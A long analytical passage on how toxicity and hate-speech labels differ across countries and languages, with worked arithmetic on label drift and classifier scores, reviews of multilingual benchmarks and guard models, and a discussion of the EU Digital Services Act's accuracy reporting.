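*D3CODE* deliberately used comments that people would disagree about, which affects how far its numbers apply elsewhere. The researchers drew half from an older dataset, favouring those with an original toxicity score close to 0.5, where annotators had been most divided. Another 40% mention gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% express moral sentiments. The regional differences persisted when Davani and colleagues accounted for these three groups. But in a sample with more clear-cut cases, the comments themselves would explain more of the variance and personal taste less, so the 39.5% figure won't hold for all toxicity data.

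Regions also often split by chance over contested comments. *D3CODE* lists three comments that divided its eight regions four against four, one of them about transgender athletes. North America labelled that one offensive and Western Europe didn't, though the two regions hardly differ on average. If people everywhere were evenly divided about a comment, eight independent panels would split four to four 27% of the time. Thousands of comments chosen for being contested would produce many such splits even if all regions shared the same norms, so the three examples are weak evidence that norms differ between regions.

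The other problem is the Chinese sample, whose 176 participants gave an average rating below 0.6, while those from Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. Two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50 years old, more than in any other country, and Davani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low scores reflected Chinese norms or this particular group. The differences between regions remained without China, but other results changed. With China included, participants from countries culturally similar to the United States tended to give lower ratings, but the link wasn't significant (p = 0.18). Without China, the link was stronger and significant (p = 0.005), and Purity's role in explaining regional differences doubled.

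In *Multi3Hate*, by contrast, Chinese annotators called more items hateful than American annotators did. It used different material (memes), a different question (about hate) and different panels. Still, a developer adjusting a classifier to "Chinese norms" would move it in opposite directions depending on which dataset they used.

### How a small difference can flip many labels

Nationality accounts for a small share of the variance in labels, so knowing that someone is Egyptian does little to predict their personal threshold for toxicity. Nationality matters more when a platform removes a post throughout a country, because the platform is acting on the average reaction there. Averaging cancels out individual differences but not differences between countries.

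A difference between countries that accounts for only 1% of the variance in toxicity labels can still reverse the majority label. Suppose 55% of people in country A and 45% in country B would call a certain post toxic. If the label is 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic, its variance across both countries is 0.25. Each country's average is 0.05 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between countries is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the total. If the majority vote sets the correct label, every post of this kind is toxic in A and not toxic in B.

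Small panels rarely reveal the flip:

| People on each panel | Two panels from A disagree | A panel from A and one from B disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 51% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% |
| 101 | 26% | 74% |
| 1,001 | under 1% | over 99% |

If national majorities differed on every post, panels of five annotators, like CREHate's, would show about three points of extra disagreement. The share of posts on which CREHate's countries truly disagree could therefore be much larger than its two-point excess. Its total disagreement of 21% isn't that share either, because larger panels would remove disagreement on some posts and reveal it on others. Estimating this share properly would take hundreds of annotators per post in each country, which none of these studies had.

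The number of majority labels that flip between countries also depends on how many posts are borderline. If posts were spread evenly from those nobody objects to up to those everyone objects to, a ten-point difference between countries in the share of people who object would flip 10% of the labels. Fewer would flip in a random sample of tweets, because most tweets are plainly harmless. A dataset of contested comments has many more borderline cases, so it overstates how often labels would differ in a real moderation queue.

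Saakyan and colleagues estimated how often toxicity labels differ between cultures. They sorted countries into four groups by whether people hold more traditional or more secular values and whether they put survival or self-expression first. They counted an item as "culturally sensitive" if most people in exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe. About 10% of items qualified in most of the datasets, including 10.9% in D3CODE and 11.1% in CREHate. Under a stricter cut-off, the rate fell to about 3%. In one D3CODE comment, the writer expressed disgust at the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries called the comment offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

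The 10% is a rough figure. For ratings on a scale, anything above the lowest step counted as unsafe, so an item could qualify because one group found it slightly offensive. The method allows for the uncertainty of small panels, but if two groups are each evenly divided about an item and each supplies three raters, the item will still meet the test by chance about 22% of the time. Many panels were larger, which reduces the problem. The count also leaves out items that two groups consider unsafe and two do not, which are label drift by any definition. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 10%, and a modest change of cut-off reduces the estimate to 3%.

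### What English posts cannot show

CREHate and *D3CODE* used only English text, which helps in measuring norms because translation can't make an insult milder or harsher. But *D3CODE* participants had to report a high level of English, so those from Brazil, Egypt or Vietnam were probably more educated and more used to foreign media than most people around them. They may judge an English comment more as an American would than their neighbours would judge a similar comment in Portuguese or Arabic. If so, the study underestimates differences between countries.

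The study could also overestimate regional differences if people who read English as a second language miss the tone of a comment. Participants in Oceania, North America and Western Europe chose the option "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, while those in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa chose it for about 2%. It seems unlikely that people in Vietnam understand American comments better than Canadians do. Perhaps fluent readers notice more often that some context is missing, while other readers settle for a literal meaning. In that case, some of the regional differences come from misreadings.

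The comments came from existing English datasets, and *D3CODE* warns that such data probably contain little offensive material about the politics, celebrations or social groups of other regions. Because the comments are in English, these studies also can't measure the judgements that matter most when a classifier moves to a new language, such as whether "donkey" has the same force in Hindi as in English, or how Italians hear "porca puttana".

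*Multi3Hate* is one of the few attempts to hold content fixed across languages. It translated the captions of 300 memes into five languages and collected labels from people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, less than randomly mixed groups did, and the United States and India agreed on only 67%. Average agreement was about five points lower than in CREHate. Norms may differ more when people read their own language, but the images, the translation and the different set of countries could explain the gap equally well. With 300 memes, the figure for a single pair is uncertain by about five points in either direction.

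Arabic could provide a cleaner test because speakers of its dialects in different countries can often understand one another's writing. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that annotators from each community could label the comments already collected from the others. Moroccan and Egyptian panels would then judge the same comments in both dialects, so differences in strictness would no longer depend on which comments each panel received. The wide gap among the three Moroccan annotators suggests that each panel would need many more than three people.

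## What a cross-lingual score means when labels have drifted

Suppose an English classifier agrees with English-speaking annotators on 85% of a set of posts, and annotators in another country then relabel the same posts. The classifier's answers stay the same, so any change in its score comes from the labels. The size of that change depends on how many labels flip and on what the classifier answered for those posts.

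### How accuracy changes when labels flip

Let d be the share of posts whose binary label flips, and q the share of those flipped posts on which the classifier matched the imported label. On all other posts the two communities agree, and the classifier matches their shared label on a share r. Then

imported accuracy = (1 − d)r + dq.

A binary label has only two values, so on a flipped post the classifier agrees with exactly one community. Wherever it matched the imported label it now misses the local one, and vice versa:

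local accuracy = (1 − d)r + d(1 − q).

Subtracting one line from the other gives

local accuracy = imported accuracy + d(1 − 2q).

With an imported accuracy of 85% and d = 20%, the result depends heavily on q.

| q, the share of flipped posts on which the classifier matched the imported label | Local accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65% |
| 85% | 71% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 25% | 95% |

The possible outcomes range from 65% to 95%. Here q cannot be below 25%, because a classifier that got every unflipped post right would have only 80% accuracy, and would need to get a quarter of the flipped posts right to reach 85%.

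The 71% figure applies if the classifier is as accurate on flipped posts as on the rest. It probably isn't, since borderline posts flip most often and classifiers also struggle with them. Muhumuza and colleagues' classifiers, for instance, were right on only 55–58% of split posts. If accuracy on flipped posts were in that range, overall accuracy would fall only from 85% to about 82% or 83%, even though a fifth of the labels had changed.

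If a developer knows both scores, the same algebra gives limits on d. It must be at least the difference between the scores, and it can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because the classifier is wrong by one standard on every flipped post. Scores of 85% and 71% therefore mean that between 14% and 44% of the labels flipped. If both scores are 85%, anywhere from none to 30% of the labels flipped.

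Panel noise also flips labels, and it may account for much of the disagreement between countries in CREHate. When two panels come from the same population, the classifier on average matches each of them on half the posts where they differ. That makes q 50%, so noise alone raises d without changing the score.

Label noise lowers the highest score a classifier can reach. If a panel's majority matches the majority view of its population with probability c, two panels from that population agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². The randomly mixed groups in CREHate agreed on 81% of posts, so c is about 0.89, or less if some posts are harder than others. A classifier that always gave the population's majority view would therefore score at most about 89%. Where annotators agree less, this limit is lower, so a classifier can score lower abroad even if it matches local opinion just as well.

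### A moved threshold and a changed ranking

A developer can repair label flips much more easily when two countries rank posts the same way but use different thresholds than when they disagree about which posts are worse. Suppose annotators in country A call 100 of 1,000 posts toxic, and a classifier reproduces their ranking and threshold perfectly. People in country B rank the posts exactly as A does but call the worst 250 toxic. People in country C also call 100 posts toxic, but only 50 of those are among A's 100.

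| Measure | A's labels | B's labels: same order, lower threshold | C's labels: different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 85% | 90% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The AUC for C assumes that the classifier's ranking within the flagged posts, and within the unflagged ones, is unrelated to C's labels. B's accuracy follows from the identity above with d = 15% and q = 100%, because the classifier matched A's label on every flipped post.

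In B, all 250 toxic posts score higher than all 750 harmless ones, so AUC is perfect even though the classifier misses 150 of the posts that people in B want removed. AUC does not depend on the threshold, which is what differs between A and B.

Accuracy is also misleading because it is higher for C than for B, even though C's problem is harder to fix. In B, the developer only has to lower the threshold until the classifier flags 250 posts. Estimating that number takes few local labels, since a random sample of 200 posts would give B's 25% toxicity rate with a standard error of about three percentage points. In C, no threshold works because the 50 toxic posts the classifier missed are scattered among 850 harmless ones, so the developer has to collect labels from C and train on them.

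Real communities probably differ both in how strictly they label toxicity and in how they rank comments by it. A developer with local labels can roughly estimate how much of the lost score comes from strictness by choosing a new threshold on half of the labels and measuring the score on the other half. The part that the new threshold recovers is due to the difference in strictness, and the rest comes from a different ranking, noise in the panel's labels or the classifier's poor performance in the language.

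### Why reweighting for label shift doesn't help

Country B might look like a case of label shift, since toxic posts make up 25% of the total instead of 10%. The standard correction for label shift multiplies the odds that the classifier gives each post by a constant:

new odds = old odds × (0.25 / 0.75) / (0.10 / 0.90) = old odds × 3.

A post with a score of 0.30 rises to 0.56 and crosses a threshold of 0.5, while a post with a score of 0.01 rises only to 0.03.

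The correction assumes that p(x|y) stays fixed, but it changes because B's toxic posts include 150 milder ones that A considers harmless. Tripling the odds has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. This is the right direction, but the posts that score between 0.25 and 0.5 need not be those 150. Any that the classifier scored below 0.25 because they are clearly harmless by A's standard are still classified as harmless after the correction.

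A developer without local labels also cannot learn that the new share is 25%. Label shift methods estimate the share from unlabelled posts. The simplest, which González and colleagues call Classify and Count, uses the share that the classifier flags. The posts are the same in both countries, so the classifier also flags 10% in B and the estimate stays at 10%. More elaborate methods have the same problem, because a change in p(y|x) alone does not change the unlabelled text. When González and colleagues simulated several kinds of dataset shift, many methods that worked under label shift failed under the others, and no method worked under all of them.

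Even the right constant would not help with C, because multiplying all the odds by the same number keeps the posts in the same order, and that order doesn't match C's labels.

### A study design that separates the causes

In real cross-lingual tests, the classifier's answers change along with the labels, because the text is in another language. In transfer matrices such as the one for 14 languages, the posts, the annotators and the annotation scheme all change at once. A crossed design would separate these causes. In an English–Thai version, researchers would translate 1,000 English posts into Thai and 1,000 Thai posts into English, so that neither country supplied all the topics. Two separate panels in each country would label each version of every post under one scheme, and no annotator would see the same post twice.

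| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two American panels reading the same version | Text and community | Panel noise |
| Americans reading the English version and Americans reading the Thai version | Community | What translation does to the post |
| Americans and Thais reading the same version | Text | Annotation norms, plus any difference in understanding |
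| Americans reading the English version and Thais reading the Thai version | Scheme and intended content | Everything together, as a developer with imported labels would meet it |

To detect differences in understanding, researchers could also give half of each panel a short note explaining the slang or a reference, such as the one to Harlem in CREHate. If a disagreement disappears among the people who read the note, it was a misreading.

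The design can also split a drop in a classifier's score. In an invented example, a multilingual classifier trained on American labels has these accuracies on the 1,000 posts that were originally English:

| Text | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English original | Americans reading English | 90% |
| Thai translation | Americans reading English (imported labels) | 82% |
| Thai translation | Americans reading Thai | 84% |
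| Thai translation | Thais reading Thai | 76% |

The usual comparison is between 90% and 76%, a drop of 14 points. Six of those points (90 to 84) are lost while the annotators' community stays the same, so they reflect the classifier's weaker Thai and any posts that became harder to judge in translation. The other eight (84 to 76) come from the change of annotators, since the text stays the same. A developer with only imported labels would have seen 82% and not known about those eight points. The gap between 82% and 84% comes from posts whose force changed in translation, so the American label for the original no longer fits the Thai version.

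The split between translation and norms could differ if the researchers changed the annotators before the language. Thai annotators might barely mind "donkey" in English but find the Thai word vicious. Translation and norms would then interact, and no single number would describe the share of each.

Existing studies make only two of the comparisons in the table: CREHate covers the third and *Multi3Hate* the fourth. Filling in the rest would be expensive. With 2,000 posts in two versions, and two panels of five annotators for each version in each of two countries, researchers would need 80,000 labels.

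Using bilingual annotators is also a weakness. An American who reads Thai well enough to feel an insult has probably lived in Thailand and picked up some of its norms, so the comparison would understate how much the two countries differ. Researchers could instead translate the Thai version back into English for Americans who don't read Thai, but either translation could introduce errors.

### Language effects on single posts

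An average over a whole test set cannot show which posts lost their meaning, or no longer fit their label, in another language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate language effect for every test item. The items are harmful requests to chatbots, but the method comes from school testing and would also work for toxicity classifiers. Examiners have long looked for questions that are harder for one group than for equally able members of another, such as a maths problem that depends on knowing the rules of baseball.

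The model gives the probability that model j responds safely to item i in language L:

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For ability, θ_j is model j's general safety, and δ_jL is how much better or worse the model does in language L. For difficulty, β_i is how hard item i is in English, γ_L is how much harder language L makes all items, and τ_iL is any further difficulty item i has in language L. α_i measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. English is the reference language, so γ, τ and δ are zero there.

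With invented values of α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0.5, the probability in English is σ(1.5), or 82%. A general difficulty of 0.5 for Thai lowers it to 73%. If this item also has a τ of 1 in Thai, the probability falls to 50%, and those last 23 points are specific to this item.

Raising γ by one and lowering every τ by one gives the same predictions, so estimating them separately requires further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues hold τ close to zero for 40 anchor items out of 315, chosen because they behaved most alike in English and the other languages. They also use a prior that pushes most other values of τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger one. The estimates are fairly stable across samples, with a correlation of 0.90 between values of τ from two halves of the data. The choice of reference language matters more. When another language replaced English, roughly 55 of the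 100 items with the highest τ stayed on the list, on average.

Poor translation explains only about 1% of the variance in τ, though a few bad errors stand out, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali examined 30 items with extreme values of τ and perfect translations. They found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12, such as a reference to an American slur or to the FBI. In five of these, the request had become less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual. Thirty hand-picked items are too few to show how common such gaps are, and Zhang and colleagues treat the gaps only as a plausible cause.

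To use the method on toxicity, researchers would treat classifiers as the test-takers, posts as the items and a match with the local label as success. A high τ would mark posts worth showing to local annotators. But the formula doesn't fit label drift well. If a label flips while the classifiers' answers stay the same, the classifier with an 82% chance of matching the old label has an 18% chance of matching the new one. A better classifier, with θ = 3, drops from 92% to 8%, so the flip hurts it more. In the model, a high τ lowers every classifier's chances but leaves the stronger one ahead. A flip would require a negative α in the new language, but the model has only one α per item for all languages. A researcher looking for drift should therefore let α vary by language and look for items on which better classifiers do worse than weaker ones in the new language.

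The model also cannot detect drift that is the same for every item. If every item were harder by the same amount in Thai, γ would include the whole change and every τ would be zero.

### Does a label survive translation?

Large language models increasingly do the labelling, which makes it easy to compare ratings of original and translated text, because the same model can rate both. In October 2026, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy made this comparison in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate chatbot answers to harmful requests on a five-point scale, counting scores of 3 or more as harmful. They then translated the answers into English with NLLB, Meta's translation model, and had GPT-4o rate them again with the same instructions and cut-off.

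| Answers | Number | Same label in both versions | Changed to harmful in English | Changed to harmless in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, translated request | 163 | 72.4% | 31 | 14 |
| Swahili, translated request | 148 | 83.1% | 18 | 7 |
| Lao, translated request | 75 | 82.7% | 10 | 3 |
| Haitian Creole, translated request | 76 | 94.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Igbo, model told to answer in Igbo | 169 | 85.8% | 20 | 4 |
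| Swahili, model told to answer in Swahili | 171 | 90.1% | 8 | 9 |

In the worst case, more than a quarter of the labels flipped although neither the judge nor the rule had changed. Three of the shifts were statistically significant (both Igbo samples and the Swahili answers to translated requests), all towards "harmful" in English. Some flips cancel out in the totals, so although 45 labels changed in the first Igbo sample, the share of harmful answers rose only from 47% to 57%.

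The judge may overlook harm in Igbo that it recognises in English, or the translation may make a vague answer seem clearer and more useful than it was. When the Igbo answers to translated requests were put into English by both NLLB and Microsoft's translator, the labels for the two English versions matched only 72.6% of the time. This suggests that some of the instability comes from the translations rather than from the judge's grasp of Igbo. All three labels (original, NLLB and Microsoft) agreed on 60.3% of these answers, and on 85.5% in the sample with the most agreement. Nawal and colleagues had no native speakers of these four languages to check which label was right.

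The texts are chatbot answers, and insults probably lose more in translation than instructions do. The check also measures only whether one model's label is stable. Still, using a different translator was enough to change the labels of many texts, so a translate-then-classify system can make errors unrelated to anyone's norms.

Model judges disagree even without translation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes one judge, Anthropic's Haiku, that rated most answers in one misuse category unsafe because it treated advice in regulated fields as something chatbots shouldn't give. The other judges were more lenient, and all of them were rating English text. A difference between two languages' scores can therefore also come from the choice of judge, particularly if a developer uses different judges for different languages.

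### Translated tests and native tests

Developers often use translated test sets to choose between models. This requires only that the test rank the models correctly, but label drift can reverse the ranking. Suppose one classifier has an imported accuracy of 85% with q = 85%, and another has 80% with q = 40%. If 20% of labels flip, the identity gives local accuracies of 71% and 84%. A developer who trusted the imported labels would pick the first classifier, which is 13 percentage points less accurate on the local labels.

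In *Gold vs. Translation* (October 2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues tested how well translated and native tests agree. They gave 29 language models machine translations of MMLU, an English exam covering many school and university subjects, in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They then compared the results with those from seven tests written in these languages. All the tests measure knowledge, not toxicity, so the answers depend little on norms.

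Agreement between the rankings varied widely. With Skolprov, which draws on Swedish university entrance and professional exams, Kendall's rank correlation was 0.89, so the two tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order. With SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events, it was 0.51, or about 75% of pairs. Random ordering would give 50%.

Translated and native scores could correlate highly because large, capable models do well on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each model's native score from its size and its result on a reading test in the same language, then checked whether adding the translated score improved the prediction. The improvement was robust for four of the seven pairings and less reliable for two, a Danish citizenship test and a small Estonian set. For SwedishFacts, the translated score didn't significantly improve the prediction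 (p = 0.242). SwedishFacts was also the only test with open-ended questions, so its format may explain the result instead of its Swedish content. Local content alone didn't prevent an improvement, since a Norwegian quiz full of local culture was among the four robust cases.

Toxicity is probably harder to test with translated data than exam knowledge. Translating a chemistry question leaves the right answer unchanged, and a translated exam fails mainly by leaving out local topics. A translated toxicity test leaves out local insults and can also have the wrong labels for the posts it includes. Thellmann and colleagues' higher correlations therefore don't justify ranking toxicity classifiers on translated data, although the cases with shared content suggest that it could work for blatant abuse.

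Many safety tests mix translated data with data written by native speakers. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 test collections, including 27 for safety. Native speakers wrote all the data in eight, two consisted entirely of translations from English, two were synthetic, and 25 combined several methods. Mustafa and Wu also criticise average scores that hide differences between languages. In a mixed collection, a separate score for each source of data is just as important, because the labels carried over with translated data may be wrong even if the rest are right.

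### Accuracy by language under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that use automated moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

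The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) supplies the forms on which platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall from the second half of 2025, with separate rows for each moderation system. A post's language is that of its offending part, so a German video with abusive English subtitles counts as English. Platforms must also describe how they calculated the figures and the "input criteria" behind them.

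The instructions for these fields don't specify who decides whether an automated removal was correct. A company could use its own reviewers in Dublin, local annotators in each country or the outcome of appeals, and each would give a different figure. The regulation does define linguistic expertise for moderators as at least level B2 (upper-intermediate) on the European scale, but someone at that level can follow a complicated Italian article and still take the expletive "porca puttana" literally.

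The regulation calls for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Among removed posts, accuracy and precision are the same number, and recall can't be calculated because it depends on the toxic posts that the system left up. To estimate recall, a platform has to label a sample of the posts it didn't remove.

Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that, from July to December 2025, automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. Global Dating Insights describes the confirmation as "subsequent checks". Because the 97.6% covers only decisions on violating content, it is closer to precision than to overall accuracy, and TikTok judged accuracy by its own rules. The figure also covers all kinds of violations, including regulated goods,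 so it shows little about toxicity.

In the example of countries A and B, the classifier with A's threshold has a precision of 100% in B, because people there agree with every removal, but it leaves up 60% of what they call toxic. In C its precision would be only 50% by local judgment, but reviewers who checked its removals against A's rule would confirm every one. A platform that wants one definition everywhere can defend checking against A's rule, because it considers that rule the right standard. The published precision then measures how consistently the platform applies the rule in each language, not whether local readers agree with it.

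The language breakdown is also incomplete. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that the first reports on the new forms from eight large social media platforms all had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. *User languages and the Digital Services Act*, a blog post from Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software, reports that only four of the eight complied with the rules on language and that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. Even complete figures would not separate countries that share a language, such as Germany and Austria.

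Appeals provide a standard from outside the moderation system, though a skewed one. The European Commission's press release *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* reports that this was 30% of 165 million internal appeals. Independent dispute bodies overturned platform decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

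Both figures are compatible with TikTok's 97.6%, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, and the appeals cover many platforms and kinds of content. The appeals also leave out people who saw an insult and didn't report it. Reviewers judge appeals against the platform's rules or the law, so a post that breaks no rule but offends most readers in one country will usually stay up, and the platform will count that as a correct decision.

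## Whose judgements existing systems match, and attempts to adapt them

Platforms measure their published accuracy figures against their own rules, so the figures can't show whose judgements a moderation system matches. Outside researchers can find out by comparing one system's decisions with labels from several communities.

### Perspective API and eight regions

Jigsaw, a Google unit, built Perspective API to score the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 1. In 2023, Davani and colleagues compared its scores with majority votes they had collected in eight regions. The scores correlated most strongly with votes from Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with votes from Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers assumed that the English version's users were mostly North American websites, so its low correlation with North American votes especially worried them.

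They suggest that crowdworkers explain the pattern, because companies that need labels recruit heavily in the Global South. They also note that Perspective API gave fairly high scores, 0.39 on average, while participants from Oceania and the Sinosphere rarely called anything offensive. The second explanation is weaker than it looks, because a correlation stays the same if one side is stricter by a constant amount. The correlation could still fall in a region where nearly every majority vote is "not offensive", because those votes hardly vary.

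The comparison has other limits. Perspective API predicts whether a comment is rude enough to make people leave a discussion, but participants rated how offensive it was. The comments came from Jigsaw's own datasets, and the earlier cautions about contested comments and the Chinese sample also apply. The study shows that an English-language tool can match opinion abroad better than opinion in its main market, but the ranking of regions could change with different comments or participants.

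### GPT-4 and five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* scored five language models, all from 2023 or earlier, against each country's majority labels in CREHate. The researchers asked each model whether each post was hateful, using ten versions of the question, and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | United States | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
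|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| Orca 2 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| OPT | 69.3 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 64.1 |

GPT-4 was six points more accurate against American labels than against Singaporean ones. Some of that gap is noise in the panels' labels, because the Singaporean annotators agreed with each other less. If the share of people who find a post hateful follows a beta distribution, as in the earlier correction for CREHate, a model that always gave the national majority view would score about 88% against the American panel and 85% against the Singaporean one. Three or four of the six points could therefore appear even if the model had no bias.

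To test whether panel noise explained GPT-4's closer match with American labels, the researchers kept only the posts on which all five of a country's annotators agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the unanimous American labels and 87.1% of the unanimous Singaporean ones. Five annotators will rarely all choose, by chance, a label that most of their country would reject, so panel noise can't explain much of this gap. But the two figures cover different posts, and Singapore's unanimous posts may have been harder to label for other reasons.

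GPT-4 agreed with the American and Singaporean labels about as often as a panel of five British annotators did. It matched the American labels on 81% of posts and the Singaporean ones on 75%, compared with about 82% and 77% for the panel. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 instead matched Singapore's labels slightly better than America's, though both were much less accurate overall.

Unfamiliar content also lowers agreement. GPT-4 matched South African labels on 80.6% of the older, mostly North American posts but on only 73.8% of the posts collected from the other four countries. South Africans labelled both sets, so the difference comes from the posts.

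GPT-5 scored lower on the same dataset, but on a harder task. In *Seeing Hate Differently*, Cai and Zafarani (2025) gave the model each annotator's nationality, religion, politics and other traits, and asked it to predict how people with that background would label a post. Its predictions matched the individual annotators' labels 71.1% of the time. Individual labels are harder to predict than majority labels, so the lower score doesn't mean that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4 at judging hate speech.

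### Texts that native speakers adapted in 28 languages

CREHate can't show how well a system follows local judgement in other languages. *RTP-LX*, by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, tests this with about 1,100 toxic prompts in each of 28 languages. Most began as English sentences from Reddit, which native speakers adapted instead of translating literally. A Haitian version, for example, could replace George Washington with Toussaint Louverture. For each language other than English, the dataset also includes prompts that contain no profanity, are hard to translate and could lead to an answer that offends a native speaker. One Thai prompt asks about the role of a monarch in a country, which sounds harmless to most foreigners.

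Annotators rated overall toxicity on a five-point scale and seven specific harms, such as insults and microaggressions, on three-point scales. They received guidelines and a shared statement of values, but were told to use their own judgement unless in doubt. The labels therefore reflect both the shared guidance and local norms. Agreement between annotators was 0.62 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

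In May 2024, de Wynter and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Mistral. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa with the human labels, but no model came close to human agreement. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, matched the largest share of human labels but came almost last on kappa.

The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults much better than bias or microaggressions. They often chose only the ends of the three-point scales and missed text that was harmful in context. The share of harmless text they wrongly flagged ranged from almost none for Llama Guard to about 40% for Google's small Gemma 2B. Kappa was up to about 10% lower in the languages with the least online data than in those with the most.

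That decline suggests a language problem, since models read a language less well when they have been trained on little text in it. But label drift could also have lowered the scores, because each language had its own annotators, whose standard may have differed from the one the model had learned.

### Over-flagging and missed hate in eleven languages

In October 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* compared five freely available systems in eleven languages. The simplest was a lexicon that flags any post containing a listed word. The second was a multilingual toxicity classifier, and the other three were guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. The researchers tested all five on HateCheck and its multilingual version, which native-speaking experts wrote or validated.

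They used two kinds of sentence. Harmless look-alikes, such as a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, resemble hate speech but aren't hateful. Implicit hate attacks a group without slurs, profanity or open insults. In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless look-alikes that a system flagged, and the second is the percentage of implicit hate that it missed. The table leaves out the smallest guard model.

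| Language | Lexicon | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
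| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

Neither the share of harmless sentences a system flags nor the share of hateful sentences it misses is enough by itself to judge the system. The lexicon flagged no harmless Hindi sentences, but only because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari script and the test sentences were in Latin letters. PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate in English, Italian or Dutch, but it also flagged around 60% of the harmless sentences.

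Differences between languages also need to be corrected for chance. If ten languages each had a true error rate of 10% and 100 test sentences, the best and worst would still differ by about nine points on average. The researchers estimated this chance gap by shuffling results between languages. Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard differed between languages in over-flagging no more than chance would produce. The differences in missed hate were much larger. For PolyGuard the gap was 39 points, against 13 expected by chance.

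AUC shows whether adjusting the threshold could help. PolyGuard's AUC for ranking implicit hate above harmless look-alikes was 0.87 in English, but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Those two scores are barely better than guessing, so no threshold would work well in either language. A larger model didn't help much in Arabic or Hindi either. From the smallest Qwen3Guard model to the 8B version, average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in Hindi.

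Native speakers who had labelled the same sentences did far better. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native annotators. The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the Hindi implicit hate, so software can process Hindi script. These results favour the view that the systems' poor language skills cause most of the errors, at least in Arabic and Hindi.

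The French annotators, by contrast, reached only 0.70, because they called 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful. These answers count as mistakes because the study scores everyone, including humans, against the labels that came with the test. A system that matched the French annotators perfectly would therefore seem to over-flag badly. The French sentences might be ambiguous, or the annotators might have a stricter norm than the experts, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

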